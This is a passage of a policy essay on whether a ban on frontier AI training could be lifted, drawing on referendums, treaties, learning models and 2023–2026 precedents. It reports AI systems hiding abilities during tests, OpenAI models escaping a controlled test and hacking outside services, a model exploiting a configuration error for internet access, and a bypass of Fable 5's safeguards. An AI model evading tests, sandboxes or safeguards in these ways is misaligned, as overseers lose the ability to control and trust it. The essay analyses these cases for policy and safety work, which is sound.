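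The FDA reviewed products it had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. A law that stopped companies from launching more ineffective drugs would have reduced the number of new drugs without harming patients.

Later evidence suggests that the FDA was nevertheless too slow. A 1992 law let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the resulting faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. But Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, so hurrying regulators does carry risks.

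The reforms also show that people harmed by delay can sometimes make themselves heard. AIDS patients protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 because they knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for. Few people could do this under a training ban, because a patient cannot know that a model nobody has trained would have found a cure for her disease. Blame would therefore probably be even more unequal for AI than for drugs.

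Unequal blame does not prove that a regulator is too cautious, though. The FDA can withdraw a bad drug after it has harmed some patients. If mistakenly approving an AI system could do irreversible harm to everyone, caution that looks excessive in a drug regulator might be about right for an AI regulator. Other countries' experience may also help correct both too much caution and too little. Americans could see what harm the FDA's delay over thalidomide had spared them because other countries had approved the drug. If another country trained more capable AI systems safely for several years, Americans could see what they were giving up by banning such training.

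### A century of close referendums

The best direct evidence on how long policies last comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who traced more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly approved or rejected since 1900 (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023).

Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, comparing referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Comparing all approved policies with all rejected ones would be misleading, because a popular policy is more likely both to pass and to survive. Whether a measure gets 49 or 51 percent is partly luck, so the policies on either side of the threshold should be similar in other respects. If many more of the approved ones are in force decades later, the vote itself is the likely reason.

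Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 and 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After 100 years, nearly 80 percent of the narrowly approved policies were in force, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the narrowly rejected ones. Most of the rejected policies that eventually became law did so within the first few decades, after which the gap changed little.

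These figures support Premise 1, but less strongly than they may seem to. Some of the policies that lasted a century presumably still had good reasons behind them, so the survival rate doesn't measure how often a rule outlasts its purpose. The comparison between the two groups is stronger evidence. Voters felt much the same about both groups of policies at the start, and Freitas-Groff concludes that many policies are in force, or not, for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want. This applies to rejected policies as well, so if Congress narrowly rejected a training ban, the US could go without one for decades.

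Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because most people stop thinking about an issue after the referendum campaign ends. He found no evidence that policies built up their own support over time. This counts against Coate and Morris's theory as a general explanation, although the theory could still hold for particular industries.

Policies that seemed likely to attract more interest after the vote persisted somewhat less. AI would probably stay in the news for years, which suggests a training ban would be less persistent than a typical state law. But an effective ban might reduce that attention, because people would have no new, more powerful models to argue about.

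The referendums covered many subjects, but there were too few on any one subject to show whether bans on technologies behave differently. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums. He also found signs that policies persist less when legislators can negotiate their strength. In Congress, for example, a failed proposal often passes later in a weaker form. Legislators have much more room to bargain over a computation threshold than over a ban on superintelligence.

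### Do agencies' rules ossify?

Agencies do not need 60 Senate votes to change their own rules, but they usually have to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and defend the result in court. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that courts, presidents and Congress had added so many requirements that agencies had become reluctant to write new rules or revisit old ones, a problem he called ossification.

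The requirements for making a rule also apply to repealing it. In 1981 the US road safety agency scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled against the agency because it had not given adequate reasons. A new administration that wanted to lift limits on AI training would have to explain what had changed or why the old reasoning was mistaken.

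In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined federal rulemaking between 1983 and 2006 and found that agencies generally issued plenty of rules, and fairly quickly. Their later study of the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990 also found little sign that procedural requirements had seriously hampered rulemaking. Some agencies are slow, however. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2012 that the workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a significant standard, and 19 years in the slowest case.

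Both sets of findings could be right. Most rules are minor, and companies have no reason to fight them for years in court. A count of finished rules also leaves out those an agency never attempted. A decision to allow frontier training again would be important and bitterly contested, so the workplace safety standards are probably a better guide to it than the average rule. Still, the Yackees' evidence suggests that an agency determined to lift a restriction usually could. Together with the referendum study, it suggests that a little-noticed rule is more likely to stay in place because nobody tries to change it than because an attempt fails.

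### Who has to act

How hard a ban is to end therefore depends partly on its legal form. In the United States, the main differences are:

| Form of ban | Who can end it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two thirds of both chambers | The filibuster, then a possible veto |
| Agency rule | The agency that made it, or Congress | Public comment and challenges in court |
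| Executive order | The president | None, beyond any political cost |
| Treaty | Each government, but only for its own country | A notice period and pressure from other members |

An executive order is easier to reverse than a statute. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A ban imposed by executive order could be revoked just as quickly, so it would offer little protection against a danger that outlasted one presidency.

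A treaty is difficult to amend but often easy to leave. Any change needs the agreement of many governments. The International Whaling Commission, for example, can alter its catch limits only with a three-quarters majority. Most arms-control treaties let a member withdraw on its own after giving notice, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. If a treaty has no exit clause, the general law of treaties allows a member to withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the member must give a year's notice.

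American practice makes leaving a treaty even easier. Joining one requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate, but presidents have withdrawn without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A treaty banning frontier AI training could therefore be much harder for the United States to join than to leave.

The convention against anti-personnel landmines, which came into force in 1999 and which about 165 countries had joined by early 2025, shows how fast governments can abandon a prohibition. Any member can withdraw with six months' notice, but a member that is at war when the notice runs out has to stay until the war ends. Members can also amend the convention by a two-thirds vote at a special conference, but the change applies only to those that accept it.

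In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined the treaty. Finland announced in April that it also planned to leave, and its parliament approved withdrawal in June by 157 votes to 18. The three Baltic states were out by the end of December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Ukraine could not withdraw under the treaty's terms because it was already at war, so it declared that it was suspending its obligations. The legality of that suspension is disputed.

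The forces that usually preserve a rule did little to preserve the ban on mines. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the issue impossible to ignore, each parliament could act alone, and no domestic industry depended on the ban. Replacing the mines took longer than lifting the ban. Finland, for example, had destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012 and had to arrange new supplies.

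A treaty on AI training could fail in the same way. A government that suspected a rival outside the treaty of training a dangerous or militarily useful system would have a strong reason to leave, even if the original danger had not diminished. Premise 1 describes the opposite problem. Supporters of a treaty may have more reason to worry that members would leave too early than that they would stay too long, especially if a major AI power refused to join.

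## Why lifting a ban can get harder with time

Status quo bias and veto players make a ban harder to lift from its first day, and other obstacles grow while it is in force. A ban on frontier AI training could cut off the evidence that would show whether it was still needed. Unused computing power could also build up, and the people who know how to train large models could scatter. But bans also weaken with time, so an old ban is not always harder to end than a new one.

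### Choosing the safe option and learning nothing

Economists study the problem of missing evidence with a model called the "two-armed bandit", named after the slot machine. One arm pays a known amount. The other may pay more or less, and a player can find out only by pulling it. A player who always pulls the safe arm never learns whether the other would have paid more.

The standard result is that a person deciding alone should sometimes try the risky option even if she expects it to do worse today, because what she learns could benefit her for years. She should also give up on it at some point. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, note that if she values future rewards less than present ones, there is always some chance that she will settle on the worse option even if she makes no mistakes.

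Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, used a version of this problem to study political reforms. Suppose the safe arm pays 1 a year. If the risky arm is good, it pays 2 a year on average, in lump sums that arrive about once a year. If it is bad, it pays nothing. One lump sum proves that the arm is good, and every year without one makes this less likely. Someone who ignored the value of learning would pull the risky arm only if it had at least a 50 percent chance of being good. Someone who takes learning into account should continue until the chance falls to

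p = μs / (μg + g − s)

Here s is the safe payoff, g is the average yearly payoff of a good risky arm, and μ is the yearly discount rate divided by the average number of lump sums a year. With a discount rate of 10 percent, p is about 8 percent. If she started at even odds, she would fall to 8 percent after 2.4 years without a payoff. She would then return to the safe arm and permanently remain 8 percent sure that the risky arm is good, because she would get no more evidence.

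A majority gives up on a risky option sooner than a single decision-maker would. In Strulovici's model, each voter may turn out to gain or lose from the option, and has two reasons to be wary of trying it. If she loses and most others gain, they will keep it against her wishes. If she gains and most others remain unsure, they may abandon it anyway. With the same numbers and three voters, one of whom already knows that she gains, the other two would stop once their chance of gaining fell to about 18 percent. In a very large group, the stopping point approaches 50 percent, which is where voters would stop if learning had no value.

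Real groups may be less timid than theory predicts. *Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020) reports a laboratory test in which majority rule did better than the rule that is best in theory, which forbids voting midway through the experiment.

Some of this applies to a ban on frontier training. Voters who don't know whether more capable AI would raise or lower their pay have both reasons in the model to avoid finding out. But a catastrophe would hit everyone, and voting adds no extra caution when everyone shares the same fate. People may also learn about AI's effects through accidents rather than windfalls. In that version of the model, a majority can experiment for too long because voters who are still unharmed ignore the losses of others. Strulovici leaves irreversible decisions, the kind that supporters of a ban worry about most, for later work.

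### How many clean years are enough?

Suppose a legislature has banned a type of AI system and will lift the ban once it is 90 percent sure that the system is safe. At present it is 70 percent sure. (All the numbers here are only an illustration.) It allows limited trials, in which a dangerous system would reveal itself with probability d each year and a safe one would never raise a false alarm. After n years without an incident, Bayes' rule gives:

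Probability that the system is safe = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − d)ⁿ)

| Yearly chance that a dangerous system reveals itself | Belief after four clean years | Clean years needed for 90 percent | Clean years needed for 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 91 percent | 4 | 11 |
| 5 percent | 74 percent | 27 | 74 |
| 0 (total ban, no outside evidence) | 70 percent | never | never |

If a legislature is 70 percent sure a system is safe and must be 90 percent sure to lift a ban, four years without signs of danger are enough when a dangerous system would produce such signs fairly quickly. If the chance of seeing them were only 5 percent a year, the legislature would have to wait 27 years. Under a total ban with no outside evidence, it would still be 70 percent sure a century later, and the ban would last even if no legislator had status quo bias and repeal needed only a simple majority.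 Ninety percent is a low standard for something that might kill everyone, and the waits for 99 percent are much longer.

The 5 percent case matters for AI because a system may behave well only during tests. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* warns that a sufficiently capable model could hide dangerous abilities by adjusting its behaviour during a test, and that current safety techniques cannot detect and prevent this. However, some misbehaviour does come to light, as when the leading AI companies disclosed unsanctioned behaviour by their own systems in 2026. Better tests would also shorten the wait, by 23 years if they raised the yearly chance of detection from 5 to 30 percent.

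Many people who want to ban superintelligence would reject even limited trials, because a system that escaped during a trial would do as much harm as one that escaped later. For them, the evidence for lifting the ban would have to come from other sources, such as theory or weaker models.

### Would a training ban stop safety research?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 debate, thought that a pause would damage alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers try an idea on a real model, see what goes wrong and correct it. Under a pause they could do this only with models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. In her view, researchers produced a lot of theory before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when they had no general-purpose model to study, and most of it proved useless.

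AI companies have made similar arguments. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it existed largely because safety researchers needed to work on frontier systems. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports a newer version from Dario Amodei, who thinks safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could with earlier ones. This supports the frontier training done so far, but it is a weaker argument against a ban now, because researchers would still have today's models.

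Supporters of a ban reply that researchers already have plenty to work on. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring frontier companies to release small versions of their models, cites several studies in which safety methods designed on small models also worked on larger ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that alignment is probably hard and that a long halt would give people time to work on it carefully.

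*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a more radical position. It describes scientists' reliance on trial and error as the main obstacle, because the step to superintelligence has to succeed the first time. On this view, Belrose's cycle of testing and correction would fail at that critical step, even if researchers had access to the best models. Belrose would answer that gradual progress avoids any such step, since researchers could use each generation of systems to help align the next. The two sides disagree about both how suddenly AI will improve and how researchers learn.

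*Does Progress in AI Safety Require Progress in AI?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, checks these claims against 477 safety papers and blog posts, nearly all from 2019 to 2025. Only 2.7 percent needed a frontier model for their central result. Stronger models helped with another 32.9 percent, and the remaining 64.4 percent used weaker models or none. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3 percent needed a frontier model, and stronger models helped with nearly half.

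None of the 43 theoretical papers needed a frontier model or benefited much from one, and about 86 percent of the work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) was possible without one. Research on testing models and supervising untrustworthy ones depended on stronger models more often. This is a problem for a ban with an exit condition, because that research is the most likely to show that a system is safe enough to allow.

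A language model did the scoring, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. The comparison also doesn't fully answer Belrose, because it shows whether a project needed the best model of its time, while a ban would also hold back the second-best models of later years. The share of work that did not need stronger models was 88 percent before 2023 and 61 percent in 2023, probably because researchers had begun to use capable chat models. If a ban had frozen AI in 2019, much of that later work might never have happened. But the share hardly changed after 2023, even though the models improved enormously. This suggests that a ban today would slow safety research without stopping it.

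The more safety research slowed during a ban, the longer the ban would have to last. Gan modeled this using judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In the model, keeping the risk of catastrophe below a limit of about 1 percent a month would require safety research to make the most advanced system about 57 times less dangerous. A laboratory that put all its computing power into the task would need at least 17 months. If safety research were half as productive as the model assumes, the minimum would be 34 months, and if it were a tenth as productive, more than 14 years. If companies only sold access to their old models during the ban and nobody else did the research, the ban would get no closer to ending.

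### Compute overhang

Even a legislature with good evidence of safety might hesitate because of what would happen on the day the ban ended. A compute overhang could build up like this:

1. A government bans training above a certain size for ten years.
2. Chip makers keep improving their chips, and researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models.
3. When the ban ends, developers can immediately use far more computing power than went into the last legal models.
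4. AI capabilities jump towards the level they would have reached without the ban, perhaps within months.

Belrose expected the computing power a dollar buys to keep doubling every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021. A dollar would then buy 16 times as much after a ten-year ban and 256 times as much after a twenty-year ban. More efficient training methods would add to the jump when the ban ended. Safety researchers would then have little time to study each new level of capability before the next one arrived.

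Matthew Barnett argued that governments would anticipate the jump that would follow lifting a ban. A legislator might accept a small jump after two years but refuse a large one after ten, and refusing would make the next one even larger. Lifting the ban would then become more dangerous each year, even if the original reasons for it had weakened.

Ending the ban gradually would reduce the danger. In Gan's model, the computing power available to a laboratory quadruples each year. A laboratory that started a year late could therefore follow the same development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put much of the rest into safety research, so the overhang would provide extra protection. But regulators would have to keep limiting how much computing power laboratories used to make models more capable, so some restrictions would outlast the ban.

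It is also unclear how often overhangs happen. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where a steady trend paused because of an outside cause and then rapidly caught up, but found no good example.

The closest example of rapid catch-up after a pause was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, but engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. Jet-powered cars began setting records in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they never quite reached the old trend and then stalled again. Optical cables fitted the pattern better, but their pause had a technical cause, because the next generation needed three separate improvements at once. After American Prohibition ended in 1933, people drank less than they had before it, which does not suggest a sudden, large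 drop in the price of alcohol. A later discussion of the search added the US navy between the world wars as a possible partial case, but left the conclusion unchanged.

An overhang can appear only after a ban stops progress completely and then ends completely, and AI Impacts suggests that such bans are rare. There were therefore few cases in which the search could have found an overhang, so finding none is weak evidence that lifting an AI ban would be safe. AI may also be unusual. A reader replying to AI Impacts argued that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

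That would be less true if the ban reduced demand for chips. AI developers are among the largest buyers of graphics processors, so chip makers would have less money and less reason to improve them. How much less depends on whether companies could still buy chips to run existing models. A government could also limit chips directly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips, along with limits on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also restrict research, which would address the part of the overhang that comes from better methods.

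These measures should make the jump smaller and so remove one reason for keeping the ban. However, they would also close chip factories and end research programmes, which would make it harder to resume training after the ban.

### Skills, suppliers and firms

A long ban can destroy much of the industry that would resume training once the ban ended. AI Impacts describes how this could happen to a young technology that depends on investors' hopes. Investors leave first, because they can move their money elsewhere within months. Skilled people leave more slowly, as students choose other subjects and experienced engineers change fields once they expect the ban to last more than a few years. When the ban ends, investors may return quickly, but a company can't quickly hire people who have spent ten years doing something else. Even a ban with an expiry date could have some of this effect if people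 expected the government to extend it.

Suppliers would adapt too. A factory that made specialised AI chips might switch to another product or close. Some knowledge, such as how to keep a training run stable across tens of thousands of chips, would also be hard to recover from documents. Germany's nuclear closures show how difficult a restart can become once the workforce and equipment have gone.

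A ban on frontier training would probably do less damage than this, because companies could still run their existing models. They would keep their data centres and most of the engineers who maintain them. The teams that train new models would be at greater risk, especially if the law also restricted fine-tuning, as the moratorium in the Sanders–Casar bill would.

Lost capacity makes a ban harder to repeal mainly for political reasons. Companies that have closed cannot lobby, and legislators have less reason to fight for repeal if its benefits might take ten years to arrive. But lost capacity also makes lifting the ban safer, because AI capabilities are less likely to jump as soon as it ends if developers need years to rebuild their teams. A government is therefore unlikely to face both the greatest difficulty in repealing a ban and the greatest risk of a sudden jump in capabilities afterward.

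### Why a ban may also weaken with time

Under a national ban, years of safe training in another country would count towards the clean years in the illustration above, though for less if that country hid its accidents or its systems worked very differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for global enforcement because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If that is right, a worldwide ban would protect people best, but it would also remove all evidence from other countries about whether the ban is still needed.

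Progress in neighbouring fields could help even under a worldwide ban. Mathematicians could work on theories of alignment, and interpretability researchers could study existing models. *If Anyone Builds It* puts more hope in biotechnology, which might eventually produce people intelligent enough to solve the problem on the first try. This way out is very speculative and would take decades. But it shows that some of the strongest supporters of a ban want it to end, and the same page states that a monitoring regime cannot and should not last forever.

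One reason a ban can get harder to lift is that training keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a frontier training run costs $1 billion when a ban begins, and the cost of reaching the same capability halves every two years. After ten years it would cost about $31 million, and after twenty about $1 million. Many more groups could then afford to break the law, and enforcement would need far more intrusive surveillance. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if present trends continue. Safety research could speed this up, because people studying existing models might learn how to build more efficient ones long before they learned how to make them safe.

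Agreements between rivals could weaken much sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two competitors that both pause while the supply of computing power keeps growing. The one behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years in which both have complied, so each side would have less time to notice cheating and respond. In the baseline case, the agreement has to be reviewed by about month 19 of the proposed 36-month pause. Matched safety research moves that limit to about month 25. These dates depend on the model's assumptions, but any pause that left chip production alone would have the same problem.

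A ban that can no longer be enforced may remain law while people train in secret, with no regulator to check their work. A government might then legalise training to supervise it, or because it feared that a rival had already started. It could do so for either reason while the legislature was still only 70 percent sure that the systems were safe.

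## Bans and pauses that were lifted within a few years

Despite these obstacles, governments, scientists and companies have ended many halts quickly, some within days. These cases show who ended the halts, what those people asked for first, and how much of each restriction survived in another form. They can't be used to estimate how often halts end early, because this section includes only those that did.

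### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, acting for the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for caution in experiments with other animal DNA.

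Scientists generally complied, although they had no legal duty to. Berg's group wanted the halt to last until researchers understood the hazards better or had found ways to stop the altered molecules from spreading. In February 1975, seven months into the halt, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. These still prohibited a few kinds of experiment, but the NIH relaxed them in stages from 1979, as experience suggested that the hazards were smaller than people had feared.

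The scientists who called the halt wanted to do the experiments, and Berg had already postponed one of his own. They could also work towards ending the halt, for example by breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Critics have objected that people with such an interest in the answer should not have decided it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, residents helped decide. The city council halted the riskier experiments in July 1976, and a panel of residents spent months questioning experts on both sides. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977. The residents took about as long as the scientists had and reached much the same conclusion.

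### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research here means experiments that could make a virus more harmful or contagious. In 2011 two teams announced they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers responded in January 2012 with a voluntary pause. They planned it for 60 days but ended it a year later.

The US government imposed a longer halt on 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories. It stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily.

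The funding pause was to last until the government had a new policy for deciding which of these experiments to pay for. An advisory board and the National Academies held meetings and wrote reports, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing proposals one by one. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS.

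A virologist could apply for an exemption from the pause or wait for officials to finish their policy, but she could not end the pause by making her laboratory safer. The policy did not settle the dispute. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which was also to last until officials had written a policy.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

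On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The regulator objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. A fault had also exposed some users' data earlier that month. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

On 11 April the regulator told OpenAI to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and ask users to confirm their age. OpenAI made enough of these changes for the service to return on 28 April, four weeks after the block began, and had until the autumn to introduce a proper age-checking system. The regulator kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. The company could sell its service for more than a year and a half while the legal argument about its training data continued.

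Some users got around Italy's block on ChatGPT while it was in force. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest precedent for a ban on frontier AI is the June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It restricted who could use finished models and did not ban training.

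Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions warnings from other companies as well.

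Officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to an Axios report summarised in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

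Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story republished by News Times (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. But the letter gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

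The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The order therefore became a de facto ban for Americans too, although it did not prohibit them from using the models.

Anthropic's staff were negotiating in Washington by the following Monday. The government wanted the company to fix the weakness in the safeguards. A week into the halt, the commentator thezvi wrote in *AI #173* that a fix was impossible without badly damaging the model's ability to write code, and put the chance of the halt ending by 1 July at slightly under 50%.

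The government accepted an imperfect fix. Anthropic trained an extra filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter also increases the number of harmless requests that get blocked. Anthropic says its tests showed that several weaker models, which the order did not cover, could do everything Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. If so, the halt had given the public little protection. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though it says Commerce Department researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

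On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It also promised to let officials test its most powerful new models before release. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

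Anthropic had strong reasons to settle quickly. It was preparing to go public, and Bove points out that the government's power to turn off its models could have put the share sale at risk. It is less clear how hard the models' users lobbied. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the withdrawal had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, yet the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American. Some European lawmakers concluded that the EU needed its own AI, because Washington had shown it held a "kill switch".

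Some limits on Mythos 5 remained. Lutnick announced that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 still needed an export licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But Newsday (2026) reported that Anthropic was restoring Mythos 5 only to government-approved American organisations and was still consulting officials about its other partners at home and abroad. The limited access was partly Anthropic's own choice, since it had never offered Mythos 5 to the public. Still, after the legal requirement ended, officials kept some say over who could use the model through an informal understanding, which Congress cannot repeal.

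The order was in force for 18 days. Anthropic could restore access within a day of the order's withdrawal because it still had the finished model. After a training ban, developers would first have to train the model, which takes months. The case is therefore better evidence that a government can reverse a decision about frontier AI than that an industry can restart quickly.

### Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic

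In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let these jobs resume one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

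OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new precautions. OpenAI put stronger barriers between its experiments and the internet and extended its automatic monitoring, which now needs about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer to gather more evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and its models behaved as intended. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

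On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found several ways out, which OpenAI says it has closed. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

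OpenAI set the conditions for ending both pauses and judged for itself whether it had met them. Outsiders could check only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by late October. The September incident came just over three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. OpenAI contained the incident, so it doesn't prove that the summer pause was too short. But a company under competitive pressure seems more likely to end a pause too early than too late.

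Anthropic's pause is still in force. The company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones.

Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that he wants time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

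Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That gives Anthropic a reason to resume as soon as it can, as do the investors who bought its shares when it went public on 19 November. He does not see the delay as a step towards a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

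### The halt on data centres in Texas

Texas has restricted the buildings that AI companies need for training, not the training itself. In 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered two halts, and only one has clearly ended.

On 3 August, Governor Abbott told Texas's electricity regulators to audit every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid. Requests to connect totalled more than 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centres, while the highest demand on record was a little over 90 gigawatts. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Data centres that generated all their own power could avoid the order, as could those in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

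On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT had completed the audit. He set no end date. On 3 November he lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later his office told the regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information about the effects on local communities, and by 16 November the regulator was issuing permits again.

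The audit was still unfinished on 3 December, when KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that ERCOT planned to complete it by 10 December and present it to the electricity regulators a week later. Abbott's office had in effect replaced the condition in his order with an easier one. The halt on power connections still seems to be in force. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports no public record of ERCOT lifting it as of 28 November.

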